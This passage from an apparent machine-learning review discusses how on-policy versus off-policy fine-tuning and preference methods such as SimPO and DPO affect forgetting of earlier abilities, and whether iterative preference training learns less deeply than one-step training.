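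In their experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts predicted how much the model forgot. The fit was close in a small image-classification problem ($R^2$ = 0.96) and looser in language models (0.71). In the small problem, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Off-policy data are therefore not harmful if they stay close to what the model would have produced.

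Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments. They also built a simulation in which on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than off-policy training. The policy in that simulation could represent only one cluster of answers at a time, so it had to leave the old cluster to reach the new one. When the policy could represent two clusters, which is closer to a real language model, on-policy training left the old cluster largely intact.

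Other work also suggests that on-policy data causes less forgetting. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers forgot less than one that imitated the same teacher's answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that even entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style.

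### Forgetting in preference training

The evidence is more mixed for preference losses. Shenfeld and colleagues used one, SimPO, to train a model on science questions, with correct answers as preferred and another model's incorrect answers as rejected. The model forgot about as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. An on-policy method that used only correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so the low forgetting did not depend on learning from incorrect answers.

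SimPO has no reference policy, however, and offline DPO seems to do less damage to existing abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that DPO preserved these abilities better than instruction fine-tuning did in a controlled comparison. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, the developers used offline DPO as a lightweight preparation for on-policy reinforcement learning because fine-tuning could quickly damage general abilities, even with general data mixed in.

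In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.071 as researchers updated its factual knowledge. Only 0.008 of that drop occurred in the preference stage, and the rest occurred during earlier continued pretraining. Half of the preference pairs were general, which probably limited the drop in the preference stage, though the researchers did not measure by how much.

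These experiments all measure how a stage of training affects earlier abilities, but none tests whether a preference lasts longer when the policy learns it in one step or in rounds. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model to the same quality on household questions, one in a single step and the other in rounds, then giving both identical training on tenancy law and testing them again on the household questions.

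The forgetting studies are relevant within an iterative run, because each round is further training after the earlier ones. If fresh answers make each update less disruptive, the policy may keep in round 4 what it learned in round 1.

### Is one-step training deeper?

One-step training can concentrate every label and every pass on a fixed set of comparisons, so it learns a task more deeply than iterative training only if depth means fit to that set. If depth means answer quality, a capable policy usually learns the same task better from comparisons of its own recent answers, so adapting the data to the policy is part of learning the task thoroughly. The exceptions in Sun and colleagues' experiments were weak policies that could learn from better answers than their own, and for Zephyr the exception lasted only one round.

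The evidence on retention leans against the idea that training in rounds produces shallower learning, but doesn't refute it. On-policy updates tend to damage a model's other abilities less, but the studies that show this most clearly did not use human preferences. Training in rounds can still produce shallow learning if the developer collects too few labels in each round, discards the old ones, or changes the task before the policy has learned it.
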